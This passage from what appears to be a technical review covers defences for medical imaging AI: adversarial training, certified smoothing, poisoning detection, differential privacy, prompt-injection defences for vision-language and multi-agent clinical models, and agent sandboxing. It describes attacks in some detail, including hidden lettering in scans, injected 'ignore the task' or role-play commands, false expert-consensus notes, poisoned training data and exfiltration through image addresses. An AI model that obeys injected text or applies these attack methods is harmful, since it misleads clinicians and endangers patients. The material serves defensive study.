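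Whether the robust model is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. On the tissue slides, it loses about 12.5 points of accuracy on clean images and gains about 57.5 on attacked ones. Its average accuracy would exceed the ordinary model's only if attackers altered more than roughly 18% of all images. No hospital has reported attacks at that rate. Average accuracy is a poor guide if the attacker picks one patient, and robustness may matter more for a model that acts without review. Still, this is a large loss of accuracy on clean images for a department to accept solely to defend against attacks.

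Adversarial training may also help models cope with ordinary image degradation. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded the test images without aiming the changes at any model, the robust models did better than the ordinary ones on four of the five sets, scoring 60.90% against 27.72% on the retinal scans. If that carried over to images from unfamiliar scanners, adversarial training could be worthwhile even in a hospital that nobody ever attacks. The evidence is mixed, though. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, found that adversarially trained models were still sensitive to changes in contrast unless the training had included such changes.

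Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested adversarial training on larger images and found that its effect on clean accuracy varied. It did not reduce clean accuracy on 6,432 chest X-rays, sorted into COVID-19, pneumonia and normal, but it did on lung ultrasound. On mammograms of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels it barely helped, raising accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points at most attack strengths. The ordinary mammogram model was already hard to fool, which the team tentatively attributes to the high resolution, but a weak attack could also explain the result. The test attack took 20 steps of one method, and a longer or different search might have found image changes that fooled the model.

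This doubt applies to every figure above. If the training software could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would prove that no permitted change fools the model. In practice it searches for a bad δ and stops, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that worse ones could exist, so a good score means only that the attacks tried did not work.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing replaces the search with a proof. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve), with a spread σ that the developer chooses. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via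 Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the returned answer cannot change as long as the total size of the attacker's change is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Total size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes. With two classes, that classifier divides all possible images by a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Moving the image towards the boundary lowers the winning class's share of the vote at a rate that depends only on σ, and R is the distance at which that share reaches one half. Since no classifier with the same votes can do worse, the result holds for any model, regardless of its size or how well its workings are understood.

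If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. A change with an L2 norm of 0.32, spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 greyscale image, alters each pixel by 0.32/√50,176 = 0.32/224, or about 0.0014. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is about 0.36 of one grey level, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

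The guarantee also holds if the attacker concentrates the same total change in fewer pixels, moving 100 pixels by about 8 levels each or a single pixel by 82. But a change of 4 levels in every pixel, the limit that Mouton and colleagues set, is 11 times too large for the guarantee. The attack by Ghosh and colleagues described earlier allowed 16 levels, and at that strength the guarantee covers changes to at most 26 pixels. The smoothed model may well withstand larger changes than those guaranteed.

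More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were right 67% of the time with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.50 and 44% with σ = 1.00. Even σ = 0.25 means noise with a typical size of 64 grey levels, which could hide a faint fracture line or a small nodule. Cohen and colleagues note that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which is plausible for a large organ but less so for a finding a few pixels wide.

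Computing time is another obstacle. The software cannot compute pA and pB exactly, so it estimates them from the votes and uses cautious bounds, which leaves a small, adjustable chance that the certificate is wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this usually takes tens of thousands of runs per image. At 10,000 runs per slice, a 300-slice CT study read slice by slice would need three million. Lin and colleagues cut the computation nearly tenfold by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation, but they tested this on photographs.

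### What a certificate is worth to a patient

A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. If the model misses a collapsed lung in the original image and in 95% of the noisy copies, the miss also receives a certificate.

A certificate for the label also doesn't limit changes in the model's confidence. If a worklist ranks head CTs by the probability of bleeding, an attacker could lower a scan's score from 0.99 to 0.55 without changing the label "bleed", and the patient would drop down the queue. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) tried to bound this damage. The method groups images by the model's confidence and limits the gap between a group's average confidence and its actual accuracy. The limit is the sum of the mismatch on clean images, an allowance for small samples, and the radius multiplied by the steepest rate at which confidence changes in the group.

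On eight MedMNIST sets whose test images resembled the rest of the data, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups with two small models, at a radius of only 0.1. It was also loose. On average, it differed by 0.32 to 0.50 from the measured mismatch, which cannot exceed 1. The bound is an approximation, unlike the theorem behind smoothing, because the method estimates the steepest rate from the slope at the image itself. Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory.

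A larger radius can make the model less sensitive to small, faint findings, because the guarantee covers any change within the radius, whether it comes from an attacker or from disease. For example, a faint nodule of 10 × 10 pixels that brightens the image by 8 grey levels has a total size of 0.31, just inside the radius of 0.32 worked out above. If the smoothed model classifies the clean X-ray as "no nodule" with that certified radius, it must give the same result for an otherwise identical X-ray that contains the nodule.

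Smoothing also requires answers that can be counted. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) extends it to a medical VLM by asking a fixed question about noisy copies of the image, extracting the model's answer for each and returning the most common one. This suits a question such as "Is there a fracture?" better than a draft report, whose wording would differ in almost every run. The theorem also assumes that the question stays the same, so it gives no guarantee against text injected into the prompt. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

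For a radiology department, a certificate is useful mainly as a warning. If the noisy copies of a scan split almost evenly, a small change to the scan could change the model's answer, and a radiologist might reasonably want to know that even when there is no attack. A margin of 0.36 of a grey level gives very little protection against an attacker who can write to the archive.

### Cleaning and checking the image

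Input cleaning, which a hospital can apply to images before they reach a finished model, is meant to remove an attacker's changes while keeping the anatomy. For example, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a median filter removes isolated specks by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, tested such cleaning on photographs of skin lesions. Adversarial training alone cut the success of attacks by 58% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12%. Combined with JPEG compression, median filtering and a further denoising step, it blocked 72% of the altered images. The paper is inconsistent about the combination's accuracy on unaltered images, describing it both as 89% of the original and as a drop of only 3%. The type of attack is also unclear, because the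 paper describes an experiment with Nightshade, a tool that poisons training images, but reports the defences' success against changes made to images after training. The results therefore support little more than testing such cleaning on radiology images.

Cleaning can also do harm. The specks a median filter removes could be microcalcifications, tiny deposits that may be an early sign of breast cancer. Compression can itself mislead a model, as *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed with an attack built from routine image processing.

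One study tested CLIP-style models, relatives of VLMs that match an image to the closest of several short descriptions and often serve as the image-reading part of a larger system. The attack shades the image unevenly, as a scanner might, changes its brightness and contrast settings, then shrinks and compresses it. An automatic search picks the combination that causes the most errors while keeping the image structurally similar to the original. The study used 200 images each of brain MRI, chest X-ray and abdominal CT. With the strongest search, the accuracy of Rad-CLIP on chest X-rays fell from 85.5% to 28.0%. Resizing and compression alone reduced it to 52.0%. The search chose these settings to cause errors, so routine compression should do much less damage, but a hospital that adds compression as a defence ought to measure how it affects accuracy on clean scans.

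Some defences clean every image, while detectors try to identify the altered ones and hold them back. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues point out that neither approach offers any guarantee once an alteration gets through, and attackers have since broken many such defences by adapting to them.

Because attacks are rare, a detector's false alarms can also far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose attackers alter one scan in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of altered scans while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one, and staff would soon stop checking its alerts.

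Chen and colleagues tested whether language models could detect altered scans. They asked general-purpose models from the GPT and Gemini families, and two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, whether each image was a plausible product of clinical scanning and delivery. Each model had to give a first judgement with its confidence, name one piece of technical evidence and respond to a challenge before deciding. The GPT and Gemini models did fairly well on clean images but much worse on altered ones, where they made many errors with high confidence. The medical models had zero accuracy on altered images for all three kinds of scan. Asking a second AI whether a scan looks authentic is therefore a poor safeguard, at least with these models and against this attack.

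### Repairing the model's internal picture

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the models recover from image degradation. The image encoder in these models cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Degrading the image shifts the tokens, and the model matches the shifted tokens to the wrong description. The fix adds one small layer after the unchanged encoder, which corrects each token by an amount that depends on the token's own values.

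Only the added layer is trained, using clean images. Its training rewards right answers and penalises the layer if two mildly altered versions of one image lead to different scores. The better version of the repair also trains the layer to make the similarities between patches resemble those inside another model that had withstood the attack better. This copies how the other model groups parts of the picture, without replacing the hospital's model.

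Accuracy on degraded images improved for MRI, X-ray and CT, and improved more with the second model's help. It mostly stayed below the accuracy on clean images, with the largest gaps on X-ray and CT. In a few CT settings, the repaired model was slightly more accurate than the original had been on clean scans, but the original's accuracy there was only 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

The more serious limitation is that the team reused stored images that the search had tailored to the unrepaired models, and did not run a new search against the repaired ones. The result shows that the layer recovers some of what the degradation destroyed, so it could help with poor exports and unusual display settings. It provides little evidence about how the repaired model would perform against an attacker who can query it.

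### The realistic forged tumour

All of these methods assume that the correct answer stays the same when the attacker changes the image. In the formula for adversarial training, the label y is fixed while δ varies. A forged but realistic tumour breaks this assumption, because "tumour" is the right label for the altered pixels. A model that ignored the forgery would also miss real tumours that look the same. The forgery is also far larger than the changes in S.

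Robust training might even make a model respond more reliably to a good forgery, because a model that relies on visible anatomy will respond to convincing false anatomy. In an example from Mouton and colleagues, the parts of a CT slice that most influenced the robust model lay over the kidney, while those that most influenced the ordinary model were scattered like noise.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to make realistic changes to chest X-rays until a classifier misreads them, then retrains the classifier on the altered images with their original labels. This is sound if the lungs still look as healthy or as diseased as before. But if the generator has added a convincing collapse of part of the lung to a normal X-ray, retraining teaches the classifier to call a visible collapse normal. A radiologist would have to check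 the altered images before retraining, because an image-similarity score cannot show whether the diagnosis has changed.

A detector could in principle find traces of the forger's software, but the failures that Chen and colleagues recorded are not encouraging. A forged tumour differs from a real one in the history of the file, and the hospital can protect that history only outside the model, by checking that the image has not changed since the scanner produced it.

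### Screening the training data

The obvious safeguard against poisoning is to find the bad examples before training starts, and the difficulty is how few there may be.

In the hypothetical case from Abtahi and colleagues, an insider slips 250 poisoned images into a set of a million, so an image drawn at random has a 99.975% chance of being clean. If an auditor draws 1,000 images at random, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99975^1,000, or about 78%, which leaves only about a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of roughly 12,000.

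The auditor must then recognise the poisoned image. Abtahi and colleagues warn that routine quality checks target labelling mistakes and technical faults, and that carefully poisoned images pass them. A radiologist would notice a large tumour labelled "normal", but might well take the same label on a subtle early cancer for an honest disagreement. Even if the audit found one poisoned image, it would probably look like an isolated mistake.

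Automated screening can cover every image. For radiology models, Abtahi and colleagues recommend combining input validation with spectral signatures. To use spectral signatures, a developer trains a model on the suspect data, records its activations (internal values) for every image in a class, and finds the direction in which they vary most. If a backdoor has taught the model to react strongly to a trigger, images containing the trigger tend to have extreme values along that direction, and the developer can remove them and retrain the model. The method works less well when the trigger affects the activations only weakly, and it requires the training data, which a hospital buying a finished product rarely has.

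Such a hospital can still compare models. Abtahi and colleagues propose running the current model alongside its earlier versions and other vendors' products, and investigating when the disagreements change. Radiologists on expert panels themselves disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, so a single disagreement means little. A sudden rise confined to one group of patients would be more suspicious. The proposal depends on the models having different weaknesses, so it could fail if two products were built on the same poisoned public model and made the same error. Nobody has validated it in a hospital, and Abtahi and colleagues leave open how much computing it would need and how many false alarms it would raise.

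They also favour models whose output people can check against anatomy. Their example is Dynasmile, an orthodontic system that reduces a video of a smile to 13 landmarks on the face and teeth and 8 measurements. People would notice if a poisoned version put a landmark in an impossible place. In radiology, a model that outlines the liver before measuring it allows a similar check, but one that returns only "fatty liver, 0.8" does not. A backdoor that shifted the measurements within the normal range would still pass this check.

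### Differential privacy

Training data can also leak out through the finished model. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a particular patient's record and the other does not. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible trained models,

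P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. (Both letters are standard in this field, and neither has anything to do with the pixel changes above.) In words, adding or removing the patient can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ.

The usual method of protecting patient privacy changes the training step. The software calculates how each example would adjust the model's parameters and shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the adjustments across the batch and adds random noise, so that no single patient's contribution stands out.

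Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training set. Ignoring δ, a model trained with ε = 1 can raise the attacker's certainty to at most 73%. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection, although real attacks may fall well short of that limit. A vendor's claim that a product uses differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε. The definition of a record also matters. If the guarantee covers single images and a patient contributed 20, ε for that patient is 20 times as large.

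Differentially private training reduces accuracy. The added noise makes everything the model learns less precise, and the limit on each adjustment reduces the influence of unusual examples that would have changed the model most. Accuracy falls least for common findings in large datasets, because thousands of similar images outweigh the noise. It falls more for rare diseases and small groups of patients. The same ε can reduce accuracy by different amounts, so developers have to measure the reduction. They have to do this for each finding and each group, because a good overall average could hide a serious loss of accuracy for a few patients.

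Differential privacy protects only the training data, not records that a hospital later connects to the model. It also does not hide general facts that the model is supposed to learn, such as a link between a scan pattern and a disease.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record, and Abtahi and colleagues include it in their framework as a defence against poisoning. But the limit weakens with every image the attacker adds. For 250 images at ε = 1, the guarantee allows the probability of a given training outcome to change by a factor of up to e^250, a number with 109 digits. At that scale the guarantee excludes nothing, though the added noise may still happen to weaken a backdoor.

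## Safeguards in the design of language-model systems and agents

Robust training and smoothing limit how much small pixel changes can alter a classifier's score. They don't protect a language model from a false sentence in a referral letter, because the model's output has to depend on the sentences it is given.

### Why prompt injection persists

A vision-language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of tokens. It generates output one token at a time, calculating the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens before it. Developers can put markers around the referral text to label it as data, and train the model to give such text less weight. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, so they make some outputs less likely without ruling any out.

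Databases had a similar weakness. If software pastes a user's input into a database command, the user can insert a command of their own, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts a similar fix in telephone networks, where engineers moved the control signals onto a different channel from the callers' voices so that nobody could operate a switch by whistling into the phone. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such separation between instructions and data, and may never have one.

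A hospital can't simply ask for the same split, because a model that ignored clinical text would lose much of its value. If a referral mentions known lung cancer and new back pain, for example, the draft report should describe the spine with particular care. But because the model uses the referral this way, false information in it can also change the report.

A warning in the prompt can therefore make a successful attack less likely but cannot guarantee safety. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that models can respond differently each time and that attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. He considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 doctored scans would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

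David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider. Developers can try to make the model less likely to follow injected text and limit what it can do if it does. Researchers have measured many attempts to make models more resistant, while the case for limits rests more on reasoning about how the software works.

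### Making the model harder to mislead

The easiest measure to add is a prompt that tells the model to distrust text in its input. Akbasli and colleagues tested defensive prompts against text hidden in brain MRI scans. The median attack success rate fell only from 0.57 to 0.44, and the median false-positive rate from 0.84 to 0.67. Three of the ten models still reported a tumour in every healthy scan.

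The same warning can work much better on one model than on another. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) told six models to treat a document as untrusted, then planted commands in it. Haiku 5.5 followed the commands about 5% of the time at most. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed them more than 90% of the time when they were to add a marker to the answer or change its format. These were general documents and fairly harmless commands, so the rates are weak evidence about false clinical notes. They do suggest that a hospital has to test a warning on the model it plans to use.

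Other defences screen for injected text before the model answers, or train the model to ignore it. An October 2026 study compared several of these defences on medical cases.

### False notes and teams of medical models

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) studied medical multi-agent systems, in which several language models take clinical roles, discuss a case and give a joint answer. These agents exchange messages but do not act in hospital systems. One might expect a team to catch a false note that a single model would accept. The researchers tested MDAgents, which assigns a case to one model or a team depending on its complexity, and MedAgents, in which specialists discuss the case until they agree. They used open models from the Qwen and Llama families for both systems and for a single-model comparison.

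The main test used 591 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. At the end of each patient record, the researchers added a passage arguing for a wrong answer chosen at random. Two of the eight versions of this passage gave the model commands, and the other six used persuasion. The attack success rate covers only the cases the system answered correctly without an attack, and is the share of those in which it switched to the attacker's answer.

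The attacks succeeded in 60.9% of cases against MDAgents with Llama and 52.2% against Llama alone. With Qwen, the rates were 26.8% for MDAgents, 21.7% for MedAgents and 28.7% for Qwen alone. A team can outvote a wrong answer only if its members make different mistakes, and here they all read the same false passage. In MDAgents with Llama, the attacks raised the share of records in which most of the team agreed on a wrong answer from about a fifth to almost two-thirds.

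The table shows the attack success rate for MDAgents with Llama, the most vulnerable system.

| Injected passage | No defence | PromptGuard 2 | PromptArmor | Check against findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore the task | 99.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Command to play a role | 97.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 15.2% |
| Gradual change of topic | 49.9% | 49.9% | 32.0% | 3.1% |
| Invented publication | 74.6% | 74.6% | 54.9% | 4.0% |
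| Claimed expert consensus | 53.4% | 53.4% | 43.5% | 5.6% |
| Imitation of a software alert | 34.7% | 34.7% | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| Claimed specialist opinion | 35.8% | 35.8% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Appeal to logic | 41.8% | 41.8% | 33.3% | 5.4% |
| Average | 60.9% | 36.3% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

PromptGuard 2 classifies text as injected or not, and in this test the system gave no answer for any record it flagged. PromptGuard 2 stopped both kinds of command but had no effect on the other six passages. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injected text and then removes it, was the best existing defence, but 23.9% of attacks still succeeded.

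Detectors of this kind look for text that is out of place in a medical record, such as an instruction for a model to abandon its task. A sentence saying that specialists recommend a certain treatment is normal in a record. Whether it is false depends on the patient, so a detector that checks only the wording cannot identify false recommendations. A stricter detector would also remove genuine consultation notes.

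The other defences did worse in this setting. A warning in the prompt left the rate at 61.1%, although it helped somewhat with Qwen. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, still followed 54.7% of the attacks. Its accuracy without an attack was 61.9%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary Llama system.

In one case, MDAgents advised preventive zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV, but advised reassurance instead when given a false note that claimed expert consensus. But the researchers also took cases in which a system had followed the injected text and asked the same model to check that text against the patient's findings. The model rejected the text 84% to 89% of the time, and they based their own defence on this result.

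A small model first sorts the record's sentences into observations, such as symptoms and test results, and interpretations, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If so, a model judges whether the observations and general medical knowledge justify each interpretation, without seeing the system's answer. The software deletes any that are not justified, and the system answers again. In the newborn's case, the check removed the false consensus but kept a true statement about the risk of infection, and MDAgents went back to recommending zidovudine.

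This lowered the attack success rate from 60.9% to 7.4% and left accuracy without an attack almost unchanged, at 81.2%. The sorting step prevents the injected text from serving as evidence for itself. In a smaller test without that step, the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records. PromptArmor was better at stopping outright commands, so using both might work better than either alone.

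The defence also discards some good advice. Adding a true note that supported the right answer raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but with the defence it was only 93%. On a much harder set of questions, the true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced it to 52%. The checker tends to reject what the model cannot confirm from its own knowledge, even though a specialist's opinion is most useful in those cases.

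An attacker who can retry also succeeds more often than 7.4% of the time. Sakib and colleagues let an attacking model see each answer and rewrite its own text up to five times. On 100 questions with Qwen, these attacks succeeded 27% to 35% of the time with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. The defence was also weaker on *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark with unsafe advice in retrieved documents, where 12% to 20% of answers remained harmful.

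All these tests used text from examination questions and benchmarks, which is shorter and more orderly than real patient records, and none included radiology images. The defence also has a weakness specific to radiology, because it accepts observations as true and classifies reported imaging results and normal findings as observations. A false statement that an earlier CT showed no nodule would therefore become evidence. A department could use the method to question opinions in a referral letter, but it would need a reliable source for the findings, and in radiology the AI is often supposed to provide those findings.

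### Checking text inside images

Software can extract the text from an image and treat it separately. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested this outside medicine, on attacks that succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model extracted the text and omitted anything it recognised as an injection, which lowered the rates to 38%, 19% and 46%. Extracting all the text and surrounding it with warnings lowered them more, to 21%, 6% and 5%. Filtering the extracted copy probably helped less because the model still received the original image, including the injection.

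Extracting text could make matters worse without such a warning. Liu and colleagues tested the opposite defence, which turns a document into an image before the model reads it. They found that one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, obeyed commands far more often in a text transcript than in an image of the same page. Using an image reduced the model's obedience to a command to add a marker from 74% to 5%, but a command to replace the whole answer still worked 78% of the time. Larger type made that attack more successful, and the model also became much worse at questions that required combining two passages. Turning referral letters into images is therefore not a dependable fix.

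For scans, a simpler option is to cover any lettering before the model receives the image. But radiologists need some of the lettering, such as the marker that distinguishes left from right, and the software that detects lettering may miss some of the rest. eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* reports that Cisco researchers showed an AI model can read some degraded text that text-recognition software misses.

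Developers may try to catch such errors by comparing the outputs of two components of a system. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancer or not. One component finds similar reference images and takes the majority diagnosis, and a VLM gives its own answer after seeing that evidence. The team placed faint text stating a false diagnosis over the lesion.

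Both components were wrong in 55% of cases when the software cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching for similar images, and in 35% when it searched with the whole photograph. Cropping kept the lettering large enough for the search component to read. In one example, the lettering was 9.1 pixels high after cropping, but 2.6 when the software shrank the whole photograph to the same size. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the components always agreed when both were wrong, so comparing them revealed 29% of the cases with an error when the software cropped first and 57% when it used the whole photograph.

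Paul and colleagues also point out that, in Clusmann and colleagues' study of 594 attacks, using a second copy of the model as a supervisor failed to solve the problem for three of the four models. A supervisor's check is worth much less when it relies on the same altered image.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, is exposed to text or images that an outsider controls, and can send data out. An attacker can use the outside content to make the agent find private data and send it to them. Even loading a picture from a web address can be enough to send data out, because the address can contain the stolen data.

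MedicalExpo e-Magazine gives the third element as the ability to act autonomously. This broader definition suits radiology better, since an agent that moves a stroke scan down the worklist can harm a patient without sending any data out. An agent that helps with reports needs patient data and can hardly avoid outside text, which appears in referrals and in scans from other hospitals. Its ability to act is usually the easiest of the three to restrict.

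Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access that its task requires. An agent that only suggests an order for the worklist needs to read the requests and perhaps the patients' earlier reports. It does not need permission to change the list, delete images or send email. But least privilege cannot remove access that the task requires. If the hospital wants the agent to reorder the list by itself, a prompt injection can make the agent misuse that permission.

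A developer can reduce this risk by separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that can act. The reading component receives the referral letter but has no tools. It fills in a form, ordinary software checks that every entry is an allowed value, and the acting component receives only the form.

Suppose the form has 12 choices for body part, three for contrast allergy (yes, no or unknown) and three for urgency. It can then be filled in 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 ways. However an attacker words the letter, the acting component can receive only one of these 108 forms, none of which contains a command or a web address. Some could still be wrong for the patient, such as one marked "routine" for a suspected stroke. Adding a free-text comment box would let the attacker send instructions again.

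*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs that keep untrusted data away from decisions about what an agent does next. In the action-selector pattern, the agent can start an action but never receives the result, so hostile text in the result cannot influence it. This works for opening a scan on a radiologist's screen, but not for summarising a letter. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent chooses its tools and their order before it reads any outside text.

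For example, the agent might plan to open a referral, find the patient's latest chest CT and send a summary to the radiologist. A hostile letter could not add a step that deletes the scan, but it could still change the details of the planned steps, such as which patient's CT the agent looks for or what the summary says. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a further check, in which software compares the plan with fixed security policies before any step runs.

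Ordinary code can also check each step. Before opening a scan, it can compare the patient number in the agent's request with the one in the case that a staff member opened, and refuse if they differ. The number for the opened case has to come from the hospital's own software, because an injection could alter any number that the model supplies. Unlike a warning in the prompt, this check gives the same result however persuasive the letter is. David C recommends putting more effort into such safeguards than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He also suggests monitoring failed requests, since an attacker may need several attempts. But checking patient numbers does not establish whether "routine" is the right medical judgement.

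### Kelly's rule for a triage agent

Brendan Kelly proposed a stricter rule in Vienna. MedicalExpo e-Magazine quotes him as saying that when an agent takes in information from a less trusted source, "its permissions should drop to the level of the author of that information". David C gives nearly the same rule and traces it to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the author of a letter would gain nothing by tricking the agent, because it could do only what the author could already do.

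Suppose a triage agent can open earlier scans, read the health record, reorder the worklist and book appointments. It receives a referral letter from a general practitioner (GP) outside the hospital, who is allowed only to request scans and receive reports for their own patients. Once the agent reads the letter, the hospital's software reduces the agent's permissions to match the GP's. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to move the patient to the top of the worklist or open someone else's scan, the software blocks the action.

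The same restriction applies when the letter is genuine and urgent. If the GP describes a sudden, severe headache, the agent can no longer open the patient's previous head CT or move the new scan up the list. It can only submit the request, or at most suggest a change for someone at the hospital to approve. During the day, approval might take one click, but at night the suggestion could wait until somebody looks at it. The hospital may have bought the agent to avoid such delays.

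Letting the agent open the earlier scans before it reads the letter would recover some of its usefulness. But the scans' contents would then be in the model's input, and reducing the agent's permissions would not remove them, so the hospital would also have to control what the agent could send back to the GP.

The rule is harder to apply when an agent reads text from several people, because their permissions cannot always be ranked from low to high. A billing clerk may have access to invoices but not images, and a technologist the reverse. After reading text from both, the agent should keep only the permissions they share, which could be almost none. The software must also identify who wrote each piece of text, which is difficult when DICOM headers include text from the referring practice and doctors copy old notes into new ones. The safe choice is to treat text of unknown origin as an outsider's,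 although this restricts the agent more often.

A department could relax the rule by having a separate component read the GP's letter and fill in a fixed form. The acting component would keep its permissions, although the entries on the form would still depend on the letter. The software could let the form move a scan up the list but never down. A false "urgent" would delay other patients, while a false "routine" would not change the queue. This seems a reasonable compromise for triage, provided staff notice if one practice suddenly marks everything as urgent.

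The magazine reports no trial of Kelly's rule, so its effect on delays and errors in a working department is unknown. The rule also offers little protection if the attacker uses a senior radiologist's account, because the agent then keeps its permissions.

### When the agent can only write

Suppose a model drafts chest X-ray reports and has no access to other systems. Hidden lettering in an X-ray makes it write "no abnormality" although the image shows a tumour. The model has no permissions to remove, and a fixed form would accept the answer because many patients have normal X-rays. Checking the patient number would not catch the error. Kelly's rule would not help either, since the model needs no special permission to write a false sentence.

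Developers could run the model once on the image alone and once with the referral letter and earlier reports added, then alert the radiologist if the findings differ. This could expose an injection in the letter, because only the second run would include it. It would also raise false alarms when genuine clinical history improves the draft. Text in the image would affect both runs, so both drafts could give the same wrong answer, as in the skin-lesion experiment.

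After the model writes "no abnormality", the hospital can still prevent software from automatically moving that patient down the queue or sending out the report. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all its safeguards. On the evidence so far, releasing normal reports without a radiologist's review would be such a case.

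## Sandboxing: isolating the model and its files

Permission checks limit what an agent can do through other software. But every model, even a simple fracture detector, runs inside a program that can open files and network connections directly, and sandboxing restricts what that program can do.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved recommendations for using AI in imaging. The document, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, advises hospitals to check a new model on local data against measures they have agreed in advance. Hospitals sometimes do this in a "sandbox", which the ACR describes as an environment "not connected to the systems used to care for patients", and sometimes after deployment, with a small number of users.

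In security, a sandbox is a boundary that stays in place during daily use. Passing a test in an isolated environment does not give a model that boundary. Suppose a hospital tests a fracture detector on old X-rays on a separate server, and it performs well. IT staff then connect it to the archive because it would be useless otherwise, and the connection removes the separation that protected patients during the test.

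An accuracy test also reveals little about what else the program does. Malicious code could copy passwords without changing any diagnoses, and it could stay inactive until the test is over. The test environment may not be fully isolated, since the ACR's definition rules out a link to patient-care systems but not to the internet. If it is connected to the internet, a malicious program could send the test scans to an outsider.

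### A runtime sandbox, step by step

For example, a model that looks for bleeding on head CTs can run inside a sandbox, along with the software that decodes the DICOM files. A small program outside the sandbox, here called the gateway, receives each scan from the archive and passes a copy in.

Running a component as a separate process or in a virtual machine keeps a crash from taking other services down. For example, Agarwal (2026) reports in *OFFIS DCMTK* that a malformed query could crash the worklist server in DCMTK, a widely used DICOM toolkit. If one process handles every connection, the crash stops the service. By default, each connection has its own process, so only that process crashes and the server keeps working.

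The sandboxed program has no administrator access and no stored password for the archive. It can read its own code, the model file and the current scan, but it cannot change them. It can write only to a temporary folder, which the gateway empties after each scan. Malicious code therefore cannot replace the model or leave a file behind for the next patient's scan.

Another of the five DCMTK flaws shows why write access matters. When the toolkit downloaded images in one mode, a malicious image server could make it create or empty files outside the intended folder. The flaw affected only existing folders that the program had permission to write to. If the program could write only to a single temporary folder, an attacker could do little damage this way.

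The network rules block all outgoing connections except those to the gateway, so code that steals a password cannot send it out directly. The rules also have to cover requests that look up internet addresses, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up.

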